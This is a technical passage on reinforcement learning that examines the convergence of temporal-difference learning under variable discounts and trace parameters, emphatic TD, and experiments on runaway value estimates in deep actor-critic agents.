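In on-policy learning, d is the stationary distribution of the policy's Markov chain, which we assume is irreducible. White's Lemma 1 states that P_γ has a norm below one in ‖·‖_d if the policy makes at least one transition with discount below one. This norm is the largest factor by which P_γ can lengthen a vector. A norm below one would make T_π, and hence Π T_π, a contraction.

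To test the claim, let c_out be the largest expected discount on leaving any state. Let c_in be the largest average discount on entering any state, where the average weights each transition by how often it occurs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

(P_γ v)(s)² ≤ c_out Σ P_γ(s,s') v(s')².

Multiplying by d(s) and summing over s gives

‖P_γ v‖_d² ≤ c_out c_in ‖v‖_d².

With a constant discount, both averages and the bound on the norm equal γ. With variable discounts of at most one, the norm is at most one, and it is strictly below one if either c_out or c_in is below one.

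White's proof uses c_in < 1 without proving it. From her assumption of one discounted transition, she concludes that a single factor s < 1 satisfies d P_γ v ≤ s d v for every nonnegative v. Setting v to 1 at one state and 0 elsewhere shows that this requires some discounting on transitions into every state. One discounted transition guarantees that only for the state it enters.

The lemma fails for a cycle of two states. State 1 leads to state 2 with discount 1, and state 2 leads back with discount 0.5. The process visits both states equally often, so when P_γ turns the vector (0, 1) into (1, 0), the length stays the same. The norm of P_γ is exactly 1, although its spectral radius is √0.5, or about 0.71.

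White's Theorem 1 uses the lemma to bound the error of TD's solution to the projected equation. The error is at most 1/(1 − s_D) times the smallest error that the features allow, where s_D is the norm. The theorem gives no bound when s_D = 1. This happens for the cycle and for the best policy in White's own three-state chain, which always goes right and has discounts 1, 1 and 0. For the policy that goes right with probability 0.75, s_D is about 0.914, so the theorem applies with a factor of about 12.

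The lemma also covers TD(λ). With a constant λ, known as the trace parameter, the matrix in the operator becomes

P^λ = (1 − λ)(P_γ + λ P_γ² + λ² P_γ³ + …).

For any λ strictly between zero and one, the lemma holds but needs a different proof. Since P_γ never lengthens a vector, P^λ can preserve the length of v only if P_γ v, P_γ² v and all later terms have that length and point in the same direction. These terms would then be equal, so P_γ would leave P_γ v unchanged, which is impossible when ρ(P_γ) < 1. For the two-state cycle, setting λ = 0.5 reduces the norm from 1 to about 0.63. The lemma fails only for ordinary one-step TD.

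### Why on-policy TD still converges

One-step TD doesn't need the norm to be below one. It takes small steps, so it needs A to be positive definite, which is a weaker requirement. Write ⟨u, v⟩ for Σ d(s) u(s) v(s). For any nonzero v,

⟨v, P_γ v⟩ ≤ ‖v‖_d ‖P_γ v‖_d ≤ ‖v‖_d².

Both inequalities hold with equality only if P_γ v = v, which is impossible for nonzero v because ρ(P_γ) < 1. So ⟨v, v − P_γ v⟩ > 0 for every nonzero v. When v = Xθ, this inner product equals θ·Aθ, so A is positive definite if the features are linearly independent. By White's Lemma 3, one discounted transition in an irreducible chain is enough to make ρ(P_γ) < 1. The argument also works with P^λ in place of P_γ, for any constant λ.

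If the policy is contractive, on-policy TD with linear features has a stable average update however the discounts vary between zero and one. If there are also finitely many states and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, standard stochastic approximation theory shows that TD converges with probability one.

White's conclusion that the projected equation has a unique solution also holds, and repeatedly applying Π T_π converges to that solution. If the projected matrix had an eigenvalue of absolute value one, P_γ would preserve the length of the corresponding eigenvector, and the projection would preserve the length of the result. The projection would then leave that result unchanged, so P_γ would have the same eigenvalue, which it does not.

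We can also replace her error bound. Let e be the error of the best representable approximation and u the difference between the TD solution and that approximation. The projected equation gives

⟨u, u − P_γ u⟩ = ⟨u, P_γ e⟩ ≤ ‖u‖_d ‖e‖_d.

If ⟨v, P_γ v⟩ ≤ (1 − μ)‖v‖_d² for every v, then ‖u‖_d ≤ ‖e‖_d/μ. Since u and e are perpendicular, the total error is at most √(1 + 1/μ²) times the smallest possible error. In the two-state cycle, μ is 0.25, so the factor is about 4.1.

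The actual loss can be much smaller. Suppose every reward in the cycle is 1, so the true values are 4 and 3, and the features are again 1 and 2. The best representable values are 2 and 4, with an error of 1.58 in the weighted norm. TD converges to 1.5 and 3, with an error of 1.77.

These guarantees fail if some discounts exceed one. For example, if the two discounts in the cycle are 2 and 0.25, the spectral radius is still about 0.71, and with a reward of 1 per step the true values are 6 and 2.5. Tabular TD converges to them. But if the learner uses one shared estimate for both states, the average discount in its updates is (2 + 0.25)/2 = 1.125, so the estimate grows without limit, even though the data are on-policy.

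The norm weighted by expected discounted steps handled such discounts in the tabular case, but it doesn't help here because averaging the two states can increase distances in that norm. Gordon proposed restricting function approximation to averages of this kind. With a constant discount below one, averaging preserves the contraction in the maximum norm, but this example shows that it may not preserve a contraction in a weighted norm.

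### When the trace parameter varies

The trace parameter can also depend on the transition. If the process enters s' with parameter λ, the target uses the current estimate for s' with weight 1 − λ and continues to collect sampled rewards with weight λ. Designers may want to bootstrap less in states whose estimates they don't trust. White shows that varying λ by transition can break the contraction even with a constant discount.

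In her example, each of two states leads to either state with probability 0.5. The discount is always 0.99. The trace parameter is 0.9 on entering state 1 and 0 on entering state 2. To find the matrix in the resulting operator, split P_γ into the part that continues and the part that bootstraps. Every row of the first is (0.4455, 0), and every row of the second is (0.0495, 0.495). Adding up the ways of continuing any number of times before bootstrapping gives

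P^λ = (I − continuing part)^{-1} × bootstrapping part,

and both rows of P^λ are (0.0893, 0.8927).

Each row sums to about 0.982, so the operator is a contraction in the maximum norm. But the process visits both states equally often, and in the corresponding weighted norm the matrix has norm

√(2(0.0893² + 0.8927²)) ≈ 1.27.

White points out that this isn't a contraction, though she misstates the general upper bound for the example as about 1.1. Her formula gives 0.99/(1 − 0.891), or about 9.1.

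A norm above one doesn't by itself imply divergence, as TD needs only a positive definite A. With features 1 and 2, however, the average target for either state is 0.0893θ + 2 × 0.8927θ, or about 1.87θ. This gives

A ≈ 0.5 × 1 × (1 − 1.87) + 0.5 × 2 × (2 − 1.87) ≈ −0.31,

so on-policy TD diverges. The cause is the same kind of mismatch as in off-policy learning. The targets use the estimate for state 2 ten times as heavily as the estimate for state 1, but the learner updates the two states equally often.

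*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* says that any two parts of the deadly triad can be combined safely. White's counterexample combines only two parts, function approximation and bootstrapping, and uses on-policy data, so the rule holds only if the trace parameter is constant. Discounts must also be at most one, as the example with a shared estimate shows.

### Reweighting the updates

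Emphatic TD, which Sutton and colleagues introduced, corrects the mismatch by giving some updates more weight. Imagine that the agent starts in a state drawn from the behaviour policy's data and then follows the target policy until discounting ends the process. The method weights each state by how often the agent would be there, including at the start. If d now denotes the behaviour policy's long-run shares of time, these weights f satisfy

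f(s') = d(s') + Σ f(s) P_γ(s,s').

The learner can't calculate f without a model, so it keeps a running number F, called the follow-on trace. After each step, it multiplies F by that step's discount and importance ratio and adds 1. It then multiplies the next TD update by F and by the importance ratio for the next action. On average, this gives each state the weight f(s).

In the two-state example with a restart, F is always 1 in state 1, because the discount on arriving from state 2 is 0 and the importance ratio for staying is 0. When the agent moves to state 2, F becomes 10 × 1 + 1 = 11. Each round then multiplies θ by (1 + 10α)(1 − 44α), which is 0.616 for α = 0.01, compared with 1.056 without the emphasis.

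The stability proof examines the matrix K with entries f(s)(I − P_γ)(s,s'). Its off-diagonal entries are zero or negative. Row s sums to f(s) times one minus the expected discount on leaving s, which is at least zero. Column s' sums to f(s') − Σ f(s) P_γ(s,s'), which equals d(s') by the equation for f and is therefore positive. Since 2|v(s) v(s')| ≤ v(s)² + v(s')², these facts give

v·Kv ≥ ½ Σ (row sum + column sum) v(s)² > 0

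for every nonzero v. The new A = XᵀKX is therefore positive definite. In the example with a constant discount of 0.9, the weights change from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.5, 9.5), and A rises from −0.2 to 3.4.

Sutton and colleagues also allow the discount to depend on the state, as long as it lies between zero and one and the product of discounts tends to zero with probability one. Their example has five states in a row, with a discount of 0 on entering either end state and 1 on entering any other. The behaviour policy goes left two-thirds of the time, while the target policy always goes right. Each step gives a reward of 1. The table also lists the follow-on weights that result from these discounts.

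| State | Discount on entering | Behaviour policy's share of time | Follow-on weight | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.77 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1 |

The behaviour policy rarely reaches state 4, but the target policy passes through it from each of the first three states, so emphatic TD gives state 4 about 15 times its original weight. State 5 gets no extra weight because the zero discount on entering it ends the imagined run of the target policy.

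The weights also make White's lemma hold for emphatic TD. Under them, the average discount on entering a state is 1 − d(s)/f(s), which is below one everywhere. For the two-state cycle with discounts 1 and 0.5, the weights are 1.5 and 2, and the norm falls from 1 to about 0.87. White extends the positive-definiteness proof to discounts and trace parameters that depend on the transition. In her example with a varying trace parameter, the emphatic weights are about 5.5 and 50, and they raise A from −0.31 to about 7.8.

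*On Convergence of Emphatic Temporal-Difference Learning* (Yu, 2015) proves that the sampled algorithm converges with probability one for step sizes that shrink like 1/t. The proof requires the target policy to be contractive. The behaviour policy must keep visiting every state and must sometimes take every action that the target policy takes. The features must also distinguish the states with positive weight well enough for A to be invertible.

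Yu's method also gave the first proof that ordinary off-policy TD(λ) converges when λ is close enough to one. In the two-state example with a restart, A becomes (2λ − 1) d(1) + 4 d(2), so any constant λ of at least 0.5 prevents divergence, whatever share of the updates each state receives.

Emphatic TD can still diverge if a discount exceeds one. Suppose state 1 leads to state 2 with discount 10, and state 2 restarts with discount 0. With on-policy data and features 2 and 1, the emphatic weights are 0.5 and 5.5, and A is −2.5. The policy is contractive, but the proof does not apply because the first row of K has a negative sum.

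### The cost in variance

The follow-on trace F multiplies importance ratios, and their product can be very large. In the two-state example with a constant discount of 0.9, the importance ratio is 2 for moving right and 0 for moving left. Each move right changes F to 1.8F + 1, and each move left resets it to 1. F averages only 10, but its mean square grows by a factor of about 0.5 × 1.8² = 1.62 per step, so its variance grows without bound.

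About one step in 1,000 follows at least ten consecutive moves right, which makes F at least 802. With α = 0.01, a single update at state 2 with F = 802 multiplies θ by about −5.4. Yu notes that such growing variances make standard convergence theorems hard to apply, so she developed a separate argument for emphatic TD. Her theorem guarantees the limit but doesn't bound how long the estimates take to settle.

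Zero discounts can remove this problem by resetting the trace. In the five-state chain, the importance ratio for moving right is 3. F is 1 at the left end and reaches at most 4, 13 and 40 in the next three states, so its variance is finite. More generally, the variance of F stays bounded if the matrix with entries

Σ [π(a|s)²/μ(a|s)] P(s'|s,a) γ(s,a,s')²,

summed over actions, has a spectral radius below one, where μ is the behaviour policy. This is the condition for sampled returns to have finite variance, with an extra factor for the importance ratios.

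Mahmood, Yu and colleagues (2015), in *Emphatic Temporal-Difference Learning*, summarise the stability and convergence results for emphatic TD and argue that state-dependent discounts and trace parameters are practical advantages of the method. Ghiassian, Rafiee and Sutton (2017), in *A First Empirical Study of Emphatic Temporal Difference Learning*, compared emphatic TD with ordinary one-step TD on Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car must build up speed to climb a hill. Emphatic TD settled at a lower error with both on-policy and off-policy data. Ordinary TD's error fell even lower before rising again. Emphatic TD was significantly slower with off-policy data.

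Other remedies have different drawbacks. Baird's residual gradient method reduces the error in the Bellman equation directly, but it needs two independent samples of the next state, often learns slowly, and converges to a different solution. Gradient-TD methods keep a second set of parameters with its own step size, which the designer must tune to the problem. Least-squares methods solve for θ from averages of the data, but the computation per step grows with the square of the number of parameters.

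### Evidence from deep networks

The proofs above require estimates that are linear in the parameters, so they don't cover neural networks. Deep Q-learning, which uses a network to estimate action values, combines all three parts of the deadly triad. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two additions made it stable enough in practice without removing the underlying instability: a store of past experience from which the learner draws its updates, and a separate copy of the network that supplies the targets.

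Recent experiments show that value estimates can still grow very large. In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained 612 agents on simulated walking and running tasks. Most used Soft Actor-Critic, an off-policy algorithm in which one network chooses actions and others, called critics, estimate their values. The main experiments used unusually wide networks and made two to 16 updates per environment step. A monitoring program stopped any run whose critic loss (a measure of the critics' squared errors) exceeded 10⁸ or whose value estimates had an average magnitude above 10⁶.

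With four updates per step, the program stopped 31 of 64 runs on a two-legged walking task and 11 of 32 on a four-legged one within 80,000 steps. The estimates in these runs were above 10⁵ when it stopped them, whereas the median best total reward per episode on the two-legged task was only 449. The program stopped no runs on a third task, HalfCheetah, even with 16 updates per step.

Network width and batch size appear to matter. On the two-legged task with 16 updates per step, the program stopped all ten runs with wide networks within 30,000 steps, but it stopped none of 24 runs with standard networks within 40,000 steps. The standard runs also used smaller batches, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of network width.

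The growth only partly resembles that of linear TD. When A is negative in the one-parameter examples, the average update multiplies the error by a constant factor, so the logarithm of the estimate rises in a straight line. Bu and colleagues found that the logarithm rose quickly and then flattened somewhat before the program stopped the run. They also continued four of the four-legged runs that had passed 80,000 steps. The estimates peaked at values from about 8,000 to 70,000 and then fell more than tenfold, but three of the four were rising again at 200,000 steps. Rapid early growth therefore doesn't always mean that the estimates will grow without limit.

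Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the critic, stopped the extreme growth on the two-legged task. The monitoring program stopped 17 of 32 ordinary runs and none of the 32 matching runs with normalisation. But the normalised agents performed worse. In the 15 pairs where the program stopped neither run, their median total reward near the end was 85, compared with 252 for the ordinary agents.

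Bu and colleagues kept the discount at 0.99 in every run. They showed that large networks can produce runaway estimates with a constant discount, but did not test whether varying the discount between transitions makes this more or less likely.
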